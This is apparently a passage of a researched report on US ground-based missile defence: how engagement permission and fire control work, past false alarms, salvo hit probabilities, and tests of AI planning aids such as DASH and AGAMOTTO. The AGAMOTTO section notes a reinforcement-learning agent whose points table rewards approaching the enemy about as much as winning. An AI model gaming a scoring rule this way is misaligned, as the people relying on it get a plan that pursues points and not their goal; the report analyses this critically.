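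The Department of the Army gives an example engagement in 14 steps. Condensed, and with the relay of orders added from other parts of the manual, it runs as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The system goes on alert because the missile threatens the defended area | Software; the crew can also do it by hand |
| Check | Compare the track with the engagement criteria | Both crews |
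| Request | Ask for "weapons free" against this missile | Crew director |
| Permission | Grant or refuse the request | Holder of engagement authority |
| Relay | Pass the answer to the crew in Colorado | Missile defence officer at Northern Command |
| Change of status | Switch the system from "hold" to "free" | Two crew members at one site |
| Allocation | Decide how many interceptors to use | Crew, starting from the preset battle plan |
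| Tasking | Send instructions to radars, communication terminals and interceptor | Software |
| Launch | The interceptor leaves its silo | Software, unless the crew intervenes |

The Army calls engagement authority "weapons release authority". Its holder gives or refuses permission to fire at each missile separately. The manual's chapters on command and fire control do not identify the holder. The commander of Northern Command directs the defence when the United States is threatened, but a passage on interceptor stocks mentions both this commander and the release authority, as if they could be different people. The authority may therefore belong to someone above the commander, in which case the commander would hold it only by delegation.

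Delegation means that a senior official gives someone lower down the authority to decide, usually with conditions. This saves the minutes it would take to find the president or the defence secretary. The manual describes something similar when it refers to firing guidance that officials at the Secretary of Defense's level approve in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) gives wider guidance on how commanders exercise authority in such operations. The soldiers at the consoles recommend engagements and carry them out, but they need permission before they can engage.

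Northern Command's missile defence officer relays the decision but cannot change the system's status. Under a two-person rule, one soldier starts the change and another at the same site confirms it, so one soldier's mistake cannot free the weapons. Operators also have a panel of switches, the ground safety device, that can block the launch signals before they reach the interceptors.

Under "weapons hold", the software sends no firing instructions to the silos, so the interceptors cannot launch. The order to fire, "weapons free", lifts this block for one specified track. The software then sends its instructions, and any interceptor that the crew has not kept in reserve can launch.

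According to the manual, GMD fire control "was designed to operate autonomously", and the Army's sequence contains no step at which a soldier presses a launch button. To keep people in control, the Army uses management by exception, in which the software carries out its plan and the crew steps in to change or stop it. People are in the loop until weapons free, because nothing can launch without their approval, and on the loop afterwards, because launches go ahead unless someone intervenes.

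The order "cease fire" ends the firing sequence against a target but lets interceptors already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to prevent interceptors in flight from hitting the target, if that is technically possible.

The crew can get permission to fire before anyone has identified the warhead. In the Army's example, the crew asks for weapons free while the radars are still refining their data on the threat. The software already has enough data to fire, but it may wait for better data if time allows. No public source gives times for these steps against the Hwasong-15, but the crew might ask at about minute 6, once the predicted impact area has settled, and get an answer soon afterwards.

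The parallel proposal, at minute 7, would then arrive between the permission and the first launch, while the crew was deciding how many interceptors to assign. Advice could be useful at this point, but a distraction would be risky because, with weapons free in force, the launch sequence would continue while the crew read the proposal. If the crew preferred the AI's plan, someone would have to change the allocation or stop the firing sequence before the software acted on the old allocation.

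The proposal would add to the recommendations that a computer already makes. GMD fire control starts building a firing solution as soon as it classifies a missile as a threat, and it presents the operators with an assessment and options. Both crews confirm its recommendations before they ask for permission. In the 2022 interview, one of their officers told Breaking Defense that crew members also give the directors data and propose courses of action as the operation unfolds.

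The Army describes fire control in terms of thresholds, limits and reserves that people enter, and does not mention learning from data, so fire control looks like a mixture of fixed rules and an optimiser. The example places the new AI component in C2BMC, which the Department of the Army calls "principally a battle staff tool and not a command execution tool", apart from its control of the TPY-2 radars. A proposal from C2BMC that carried no authority would fit that description, but it would give the crew a second machine recommendation to compare with the first.

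### What is secret or out of date

The details of the procedure are probably more likely to have changed than the order of the steps. Strategic Instruction 534-16 is 15 years old, and Hayes warns that newer rules may have replaced it. In the released copy, Strategic Command blacked out the ten measures it uses to judge warning performance, as well as how officers would report an attack if both main satellite processing sites failed.

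The Army's 2019 manual omits the LRDR radar in Alaska from its list of sensors. It assigns the crews to Strategic Command in daily operations and to Northern Command in combat, but these assignments may have changed, because the Army's 2023 manual reflects later changes to the plan that divides work among the commands. The 2019 manual explains the purpose of engagement criteria and battle plans but not their current contents. An outsider can therefore follow the path of a decision without knowing exactly which readings would lead a crew to ask for weapons free.

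### Four false alarms

The GMD firing procedure has been used only in tests and exercises, but officers have had to use warning procedures during false alarms of a missile attack, twice in the United States, once in the Soviet Union and once in Russia.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

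In this case the procedure prevented the error because it made officers compare the display with the sensors. It also created some of the danger by sending aircraft up before officers had finished checking. Officers had to check the sensors themselves because exercise data enters the system after the sensors and can make infrared and radar reports appear to agree on the display.

After the separation between practice and real data broke down in 1979, NORAD built a separate site for testing its software. Under the 2011 instruction, crews say "exercise" three times at the start of any practice voice report. However, GMD fire control still allows soldiers to train and run system tests on the operational equipment while it stands ready. The Department of the Army presents this as an advantage because crews stay proficient without leaving their posts, but it depends on the same separation between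 practice and real data.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 incoming missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the totals changed erratically, command posts received different numbers and the sensors detected no launches, so officers in a threat assessment conference concluded that there was no attack. The fault returned three days later. Engineers then traced it to the chip, and NORAD added a check for corrupted messages.

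The procedure worked again, with help from people who noticed that the numbers made no sense. They were lucky that the faulty chip did not put the same believable number on every screen, which would have given them one less reason for doubt and left them dependent on the sensors.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported one American missile launch, and then four more. The system rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he said in later interviews that he had put the odds at about even. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack only some minutes later, when any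 missiles would have risen above the horizon, and they detected none. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's judgement stopped the error at the first level. By most accounts, his instructions were to pass the warning on as valid, and another officer might have done so. It is less certain that this would have led to war, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and the lack of radar confirmation might have held them back.

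Petrov's reasoning would also give the wrong answer in the example, because an officer who believed that nobody attacks with so few missiles would dismiss a real North Korean ICBM that came alone. His reasoning was sound when the suspected attacker was a superpower with thousands of warheads, but crews cannot apply it to every attacker.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII with instruments for studying the aurora, but its flight resembled that of an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard.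 Analysts disagree about how seriously anyone considered a response.

The procedure for sharing launch notices failed, but the procedure for raising the alarm worked much as intended. The leaders were willing to wait for more tracking data, which ended the crisis. Dual phenomenology can show that an object exists but not why someone launched it, so it could not have prevented an alarm about a real rocket, which produces both heat and a radar echo.

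Strategic Command's instruction has a category for planned domestic and cooperative launches, including small research rockets that its sensors might pick up unexpectedly. The category helps only if notice of the launch reaches the person at the console. North Korea does not normally announce its missile tests beforehand, so the crew in the example would have to rely on the trajectory.

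## The courses of action open to the defender and how they are compared

Once the holder of engagement authority has given permission to fire, someone still has to decide how many interceptors to fire at a target and when. The crew starts from the preset battle plan, which reflects a rule for these choices called a shot doctrine.

At minute 7 in the example, five courses of action are open:

| Option | Cost in interceptors | Cost in time |
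|---|---|---|
| Fire a salvo at once | Four or five for each object that might be the warhead | None, but the shots rely on an early track |
| Fire, assess the result, fire again if needed | Fewer on average | The first interceptor's flight plus the assessment |
| Hold some back for a second missile | None now, but fewer shots at the first missile | None |
| Retask sensors to improve discrimination | None | Minutes of observation, if the crew holds fire meanwhile |
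| Wait | None | Each minute comes off a firing window of about 19 |

The defender can combine some of these courses of action; only firing now and waiting are mutually exclusive. C2BMC can point a radar at the cloud of objects while interceptors are already flying, and a crew can fire four interceptors and keep the rest.

The figure of four or five comes from the American Physical Society. The interceptors' scarcity matters more than their price, because there are few spares beyond the 44 in the silos, even for tests.

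In shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires, assesses the result and fires again. Suppose the first interceptor launches at minute 8 and meets the warhead 4,000 km away. At 7.2 km per second the flight takes just over nine minutes, so the result comes at about minute 17. The last useful shot is at about minute 24, so the crew has seven minutes to judge the result and launch again, which is probably too little time to assess a second shot and launch a third.

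The "look" in shoot-look-shoot is also its weak part. GMD has never tried the method in a test, and the American Physical Society doubts that GMD's sensors could reliably confirm a warhead's destruction. One of these, the Space-based Kill Assessment system, uses 22 small infrared sensor packages on commercial satellites to detect the flash of a collision. The packages cannot track objects and were not designed to distinguish a hit on a warhead from a hit on a decoy. A crew that mistook a hit on a decoy for a hit on a warhead would stop firing too early. DOT&E adds that the Missile Defense Agency's models of the debris left by an interception still need validation.

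### What a salvo adds

Let p be the chance that one interceptor destroys the warhead. If the interceptors fail independently, so that one miss doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all n miss is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

GMD interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society, which gives a hit probability of p = 0.55 per interceptor. The chance that all four interceptors in a salvo miss is 0.45^4, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 96 per cent.

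Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the interceptors share a flaw that makes them all miss. To keep each interceptor's overall chance of hitting at 55 per cent, it must hit 61 per cent of the time when the flaw is absent (0.55 ÷ 0.9). The salvo of four then succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.39^4), or 88 per cent. The risk to Los Angeles almost triples, from 4 to 12 per cent, although each interceptor's overall chance of hitting is unchanged.

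| Interceptors fired | Chance of a hit, independent failures | Chance of a hit, 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative. No public source gives the chance of a shared flaw, so the 10 per cent is invented. But such flaws do occur. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, mentions a guidance problem common to GMD interceptors that took nearly a decade to diagnose and fix. The test record is consistent with both columns of the table, because a 55 per cent success rate for single shots can't be used to work out how often several would fail together.

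A shared flaw makes shoot-look-shoot less attractive too. In this method, a crew fires two interceptors, assesses the result, and fires two more only if both miss. If failures are independent, this uses 2.4 interceptors on average instead of four, with the same 96 per cent chance of success, provided the assessment is always right and there is time for it. However, if a shared flaw is possible, two misses make it more likely. In the illustration, its probability rises from 10 to 42 per cent, and the second pair has a 49 per cent chance of a hit instead of 80. The crew could improve the odds by choosing a different type of kill vehicle for the second pair. The fleet contained three types in 2019, by CSIS's count. Switching types would not help if the problem was a decoy that fools all three.

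It is easy to confuse a salvo's chance of stopping a missile with a single interceptor's. In October 2017 President Trump claimed that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time". Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) had already traced official claims in the "high 90s" to the assumption of four interceptors per target. Under the salvo formula, four interceptors need only a 58 per cent chance of success each to reach 97 per cent together. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that a president who believed the higher figure applied to every interceptor might be tempted to strike North Korea first.

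### How much the test record proves

Twenty tests are a small sample. If they were fair trials of one unchanging system, a 95 per cent confidence interval for p would run from about 34 to 74 per cent. Still assuming independent failures, a salvo of four would then have a chance of success between 81 and more than 99 per cent.

The interception tests were not fair trials in that sense, and critics and defenders disagree about whether the record overstates or understates the system's performance. The American Physical Society argues that it overstates it. Only two tests used targets representing the warheads of ICBM-range missiles. In every successful interception, planners had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When decoys were used, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance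 to use the difference. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been so few. By comparison, the Navy test-fires its Trident missile about five times a year.

The Missile Defense Agency replied to the first edition of the physicists' study in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* (2022). Its spokesman, Robert Carver, said that GMD had faced ICBM targets in two operationally realistic tests since 2017 and had hit both, even though the targets used countermeasures. Officials have long argued that outside studies rely on data that is old and, because of secrecy, inaccurate. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, answered that his group's information was current and sufficient for general questions of this kind.

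CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development* reports that tests exposed faults and helped engineers to refine the interceptor. This is a better reason to discount the early failures, because a failure should count for less once its cause is gone. All three interception tests from 2017 to 2023 succeeded, which fits this account and is encouraging. It is not conclusive, because an interceptor with a 55 per cent chance of success in each test would also succeed three times in a row about one time in six.

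The only salvo test took place on 25 March 2019. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* reported that two interceptors left Vandenberg about 50 seconds apart and flew towards one ICBM-class target. The first hit the target. The second observed the collision and then struck a piece of the remaining debris, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *Two interceptors on one target validate GMD system improvements* (2019). The test showed that two interceptors can work closely together. Because the first interceptor hit, the test could not show how often a second one succeeds after the first has missed, which the salvo formula requires. No test has used four interceptors.

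DOT&E and the American Physical Society disagree less about the example than their main conclusions suggest. DOT&E credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society concedes that the full system "may provide some capability" against a single missile of that sort. They disagree about how likely the missile is to carry countermeasures that are harder to defeat.

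### Decoys and the value of better data

A balloon decoy can look much like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors. An attacker can also put the warhead itself inside a balloon, so that the defender has no bare warhead to look for. US intelligence believes North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, though it has not shown them in a long-range test. According to the American Physical Society, lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but engineers could test warhead-hiding balloons on the ground without being observed.

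Like a shared flaw, a wrong choice of object defeats the whole salvo. Suppose the system picks the right object half the time, and four interceptors have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 96 per cent, or 48 per cent. A fifth interceptor adds one percentage point, whereas raising the chance of picking the right object from 50 to 60 per cent adds almost ten. Retasking a radar to make that improvement is therefore worth far more than another launch.

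It is doubtful that the crew could get such an improvement in time. The LRDR radar in Alaska can watch several missiles for long periods, but its longer wavelength gives it lower resolution than the floating Sea-Based X-band Radar. The floating radar must already be in the right place, and its field of view is too narrow to follow several missiles at once. The kill vehicle's sensor first detects the objects about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Existing kill vehicles have little ability to take in new data from other sensors after they separate from the booster, so radar data is most useful before then.

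Waiting cannot solve the decoy problem for GMD. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in roughly the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes, and GMD interceptors work above the atmosphere. The case for waiting therefore depends on what the defender can learn from the radars before minute 24.

The defender can instead fire at every object that might be the warhead. At four interceptors per object, a stock of 44 covers 11 objects, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten good decoys could use it up.

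### When a second missile may follow

Choosing how many interceptors to send at each missile is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since 1959 (Das, 2019, *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*). In the basic form, a missile threatens something of value V, and the defender sends x interceptors at it, each with probability p of destroying it. The expected loss from that missile is V × (1 − p)^x. The planner looks for the allocation of available interceptors that minimises the total expected loss from all the missiles.

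With one missile and no possibility of another, the sum has a single term, which shrinks with every interceptor fired, so it is smallest when the defender fires all 44. Holding an interceptor back has value only if there might be a second missile.

If the crew can recognise the warhead, holding back hardly hurts, because four shots at the first missile leave 40. Decoys change this. Two missiles with six credible objects each would need 48 interceptors. Suppose that for such reasons only eight are available for two missiles that threaten cities of equal value, with p = 0.55 and independent failures. The best split depends on how likely the second launch is:

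- If it is certain, fire four at the first missile and keep four.
- If its probability is 20 per cent, fire five and keep three.
- If its probability is 5 per cent, fire six and keep two.

The crew would have to choose before knowing whether the second missile was coming. Even a good allocation of interceptors cannot make a large attack safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) calculates the chance that at least one of several missiles gets through as 1 minus the product of the chances of stopping each one, again assuming independence. If each of ten missiles has a 96 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one gets through is 34 per cent. That defence would use 40 interceptors, and the calculation is based on an attack without convincing decoys.

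A first interception could also make a second harder. If the warhead exploded when the interceptor struck it, or a fuse set it off just before, the blast would leave a large cloud of electrically charged gas. The American Physical Society calculates that a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would produce a cloud more than 400 km across. The early-warning radars could not track objects in or behind it, and the other radars would be less able to distinguish warheads from other objects. Adding up the losses from each missile separately leaves out this effect.

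Supporters of missile defence accept that the stock of interceptors is too small. The Heritage Foundation's *Next-Generation Interceptor Needed in Greater Quantities* argues that the planned 20 new interceptors are too few and calls for at least 64. Each is to carry several kill vehicles, so one launch could engage several objects. Lockheed Martin says the new interceptor will be fielded in 2030, but CSIS reports that the flight test demonstration is not due until 2029. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the present defence as limited and its effectiveness as "eroding" against more advanced threats.

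The Atlantic Council nevertheless considers today's defences effective against the threats they were designed for. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis. That is a reasonable case for having interceptors even at 55 per cent, but a crew can't use it to decide how many to fire.

### Measurements and judgements in the calculation

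Sensors and equipment supply some of the inputs. Radars measure the missile's position and speed, with known margins of error, and fire control reports which interceptors are ready. These determine the firing window.

Estimates of hit probability rest on judgement as well as test results, because somebody has to decide which tests resemble the attack at hand. Mostly Missile Defense's *Updated List of Claims about GMD Effectiveness* (2017) shows how much these estimates can differ, even between officials with access to secret data. In June 2009 the Missile Defense Agency's director put his confidence of shooting down a North Korean missile at "ninety percent plus". About two days later the Pentagon's departing chief tester spoke of "a reasonable chance".

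The chance of a second launch is even less certain. Satellites would report a second missile within a minute of its launch, and the American Physical Society's baseline salvo has less than a minute between missiles, so by minute 7 the crew would know whether the first missile was part of such a salvo. The remaining risk is a later launch, perhaps after North Korea has seen how the defence responded. Estimating that risk means guessing the intentions of a few people in Pyongyang. Das's air-defence model, which was not designed for ICBMs, has a similar problem. Its users enter a "conflict level" between 0 for peace and 1 for full-scale war, and the program uses their opinion in ranking threats.

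Nobody can measure the value of what is defended, either. This doesn't affect the allocation when a single missile is aimed at Los Angeles, because there is no other target to compare the city with. If a second missile were heading for a missile field in Montana or a smaller city, the planner would need a ratio between the values of the two targets. That ratio could be based on deaths or on the ability to retaliate, and these can favour opposite allocations. Software can find the best split of interceptors for any ratio in a fraction of a second, but the ratio is a political choice that people have to make before the launch.

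## How AI aids generate courses of action, and how they have performed in tests

Developers have tried three main ways of using software to generate courses of action and estimate their outcomes. One predicts the chance of a hit and passes it to an optimiser, another simulates how options would unfold, and a third uses a language model to draft options. Most published tests of such software come from air and land warfare, and the best known are the US Air Force's DASH trials.

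### Predicting hits and choosing the shots

In the first design, a trained model supplies the hit probabilities that an optimiser needs. Applied to the Hwasong-15 in the example, it would work like this:

1. The software takes in the missile's track, the scores of the objects flying with it and the list of ready interceptors at each site.
2. For every possible shot, meaning a site, a launch time and an object to aim at, the trained model estimates the chance of a hit.
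3. The optimiser combines shots into plans, discards those that break a rule (such as a minimum reserve) and calculates each remaining plan's chance of destroying the warhead.
4. The crew receives a short ranked list with a probability beside each plan.

A computer can easily combine the shots into plans. If interceptors can leave either site at half-minute intervals from minute 8 to minute 24, there are 66 possible shots at one object and about 864,500 ways to choose four of them, counting plans in which several interceptors leave together. Most of these plans are nearly identical, and a laptop could score them all in seconds.

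Estimating the hit probabilities is much harder. A model learns them from records of interception attempts, and GMD has made only 20 since 1999. Developers would have to train the model mostly on simulated interceptions, so its estimates would reflect the assumptions of the simulation's programmers about decoys, sensors and kill vehicles. If the simulation left out a flaw that all the interceptors share, the model's estimates could not account for it.

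The optimiser can then make the model's errors worse, because it picks the plan with the highest estimate, which may be high only because it is wrong. Suppose ten plans all use shots with a true hit probability of 55 per cent, and the model's estimates of that probability are independently off by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, two interceptors would have a 91 per cent chance of stopping the warhead, but their real chance is about 80 per cent. Because of this error, the software might advise the crew to save two interceptors.

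Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Developers can reduce it by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. But to do this properly they need to know roughly how large the errors are, which is hard to estimate from twenty tests.

### Playing the options forward

A simulation can handle sequences of decisions, such as firing two interceptors, assessing the result and firing two more. The software needs a starting situation, a simulator and a rule for scoring outcomes. In each run, it randomly determines whether each interceptor hits, whether the sensors read the result correctly and whether a second missile follows. It repeats this thousands of times for each plan, averages the scores and ranks the plans. If there are too many plans to test each one fully, a search procedure concentrates on those that did well in early runs.

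The averages can look more trustworthy than they are. After 10,000 runs of a four-interceptor salvo with independent failures, the software would report a 96 per cent chance of success, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. But if the interceptors had the 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw from the earlier illustration, the true figure would be 88 per cent. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the overestimate.

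A US Army research project shows that the search and the scoring rule can fail too. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype that connects a combat simulator to a map-based planning tool that soldiers already use widely. Its simpler mode plays back a plan made by a person. This worked for a squad moving along a set route, although the simulated soldiers could not scout ahead, take cover in buildings or call in artillery. Corbett has not yet tested whether the prototype helps real leaders to plan.

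In the other mode, the software had to find a plan itself. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the time small-unit leaders have to plan. He ran the training on an off-the-shelf computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, to represent what a unit might have in the field.

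The standard version finished in 3.8 hours, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed. Its score levelled off, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then ran four variants, each with one setting changed, and none met his standard of success. He thinks the training probably settled too early on a plan that was better than similar plans, and so missed a very different one that a human leader might have found.

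The published points table suggests a further explanation. The variant with the highest average score, 8.66, recorded no kills at all. Apart from kills, the only listed way to earn points was to move closer to the enemy, which earned 0.002 points per decision. An episode could last 5,000 steps, so if each step counted as a decision, approaching could earn up to 10 points. Killing ten enemies and destroying their unit earned 9.5. A squad could therefore score about as well by approaching for as long as possible as by winning. Corbett does not draw this inference from the numbers.

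A missile-defence simulation would also need a scoring rule, which could be flawed in a similar way. If developers gave too many points for saving interceptors, the program would learn to fire too few.

Corbett's next idea is to start the training from the human leader's own plan, so that the program improves on a sensible example instead of moving at random. He has not tested this yet. It might save a lot of time, but the software's version could keep a mistake from the leader's plan.

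Training time should be less of an obstacle for GMD than for an infantry squad. The silos don't move and the likely launch areas are known, so developers could train a program for months before any launch. Its performance would depend on how accurately they had guessed the attack.

### Drafting options in words

The use of language models for this work is more recent. A developer gives the model the commander's orders, the relevant doctrine and a list of available forces. The developer supplies maps as coordinates, written descriptions or, if the model accepts images, pictures. The model then writes one or more options, building the text piece by piece from likely continuations. A person reads the draft and asks for changes, and the model rewrites it.

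An early example was COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich described in 2024. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the near-term part of a bigger vision for the US Army. Staff would correct a plan in ordinary language, for example by telling the software to plan an approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen. The software would also give success probabilities and estimates of its own uncertainty. The paper sets out what Army researchers hoped for, illustrated with invented stories about soldiers, and offers no evidence of performance.

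A language model writes plausible launch times without calculating any trajectories, unless developers connect it to a program that does the physics. It can also invent facts or overlook limits that are missing from the documents it received. In the parallel proposal, the optimiser calculates the launch times and the language model only explains them, though its explanation could still misdescribe the plan.

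*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes a system in which a language model handles the first of several steps. The model extracts the tasks, their purpose and the constraints from the order sent by higher headquarters. Other models process images, speech and streams of sensor data, and the system merges their results into a map of the enemy. It then generates options, simulates a battle between each one and the enemy's most likely plan, and ranks them by chance of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander sees both the ranking and the reasons for it.

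A generative model, which produces new data resembling its training data, estimates where unseen enemy units are by fitting the enemy's doctrine to the terrain. The enemy map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. A missile-defence display could usefully make the same distinction, because a crew needs to know whether a radar measured something or a classifier inferred it.

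The South Korean design is a conceptual framework, illustrated with a battalion that has to seize a hill and a road. Its designers claim that current AI can generate every possible option if it has the necessary data. They also warn that a mistake in the first stage, mission analysis, is likely to produce flawed options later. Their simulated battle would learn from doctrine, expert discussions and historical combat data, but GMD has only doctrine and experts to draw on because it has no combat history.

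Scale AI advertises this type of software in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The advertisement cites results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe, but does not explain how the company measured the 36 per cent. According to Corbett, Thunderforge uses language models for planning across a whole theatre of war, which large staffs carry out. The South Korean paper also relays reports that Anthropic's Claude helps to prioritise potential targets in Maven, a US intelligence system. Language models are therefore already used in military operations, but the reported use is in intelligence analysis, not in firing interceptors at missiles.

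### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force held three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025, followed by a larger one called MASH in 2026. Software teams built prototypes within a week or two, and the Air Force compared the prototypes' output with the work of military crews.

| Trial | Date | Software teams | Military participants | Task |
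|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Four companies and one military team | US and Canadian battle managers | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Six companies and one military team | Battle management crews | Match weapons to targets |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Six companies and one military team | US, Canadian and British operators | Build complete courses of action |
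| MASH | May 2026 | Six companies and one military team | US Air Force and Space Force operators | Do all three tasks in sequence |

Most of the results come from an Air Force public affairs writer whose wing was involved in the trials. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews in DASH 1 decided seven times faster with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was about the same as the crews'. The crews first worked without the tools, then used them on similar scenarios, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

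DASH 2 is the trial most similar to assigning interceptors. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Its accuracy was "on par with human performance".

Major General Robert Claude, an officer on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account at an Air Force conference in September 2025. (He has no connection with the language model of the same name.) According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. That makes the software about 400 times faster per option. However, he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

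The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The software had failed to take the weather into account, which is a different fault from the hallucination in the headline, where a model makes something up. General Claude blamed the two-week development time and expected later versions to include such factors. That is a reasonable expectation for weather, but developers can only add a factor after somebody notices it is missing.

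He did not say what share of the options was unusable. The nearest published figure is in Henley's account of DASH 2, where one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. She projects that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure did not come from a test.

At a 70 per cent success rate, three options in a list of ten would fail, and someone would have to check the list to find them. If each check took two minutes, the list would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews needed to write three options themselves and slightly longer than the firing window in the example. A tool for GMD should therefore offer very few options, and its developers should measure how long people take to check them.

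### The 97 per cent result

The most impressive figures come from DASH 3, in which participants had to plan complete operations, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, as saying that the software needed less than a minute. Of the best tool's options, 97 per cent were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

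The Air Force's account does not give the average for the other tools, the number of options or the identity of the judges. The 97 per cent is the winning tool's score, and outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error for it. The 48 per cent also makes the earlier claim about DASH 2 less reassuring, because software that matches human accuracy will still often be wrong if people are often wrong. The Air Force did not publish the human score for DASH 2.

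Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand and then worked under time pressure. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use.

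The comparison was thus between well-prepared software and people working on unfamiliar problems. It still shows an advantage of software, because people under stress forget things they have read and, as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget". But GMD crews qualify on one task and rehearse it repeatedly, so they would probably do much better at it than the DASH 3 participants did at theirs.

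DASH 3 was also a poor test of whether developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but the participants had received a fixed set of checked data. Breaking Defense points out that giving a model such data is a well-established way to reduce hallucinations. During a real attack, the data would change and some of it might be false.

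One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Staff with an afternoon to finish the plan would welcome that, but a GMD crew at minute 7 would have to find and fix the remaining 20 per cent while the launch sequence continued.

None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund. He added that generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Even if software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, the whole plan would be right only 67 per cent of the time, assuming that errors were independent and nobody checked the work.

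### MASH joins the tools together

MASH, the "multi" version of DASH, was a first attempt to connect several of these steps. One tool proposed what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the Air Force Research Laboratory built software that let the companies' tools exchange data and gave users a single interface. Operators looked for faults in the tools' reasoning, and programmers sitting behind them made corrections.

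The main performance figure comes from one user, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The laboratory's lead for the trial described a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of options during the second week. Neither gave the share of options that experts judged usable. In July 2026 Ohlund said that the team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

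MASH so far supports the claim that tools from different companies can work together quickly. The Air Force has not yet published error rates for the whole chain, so it is unclear whether mistakes pass from one tool to the next. Those error rates would be the most relevant result for the parallel proposal, in which the classifier, optimiser and language model form a similar chain.

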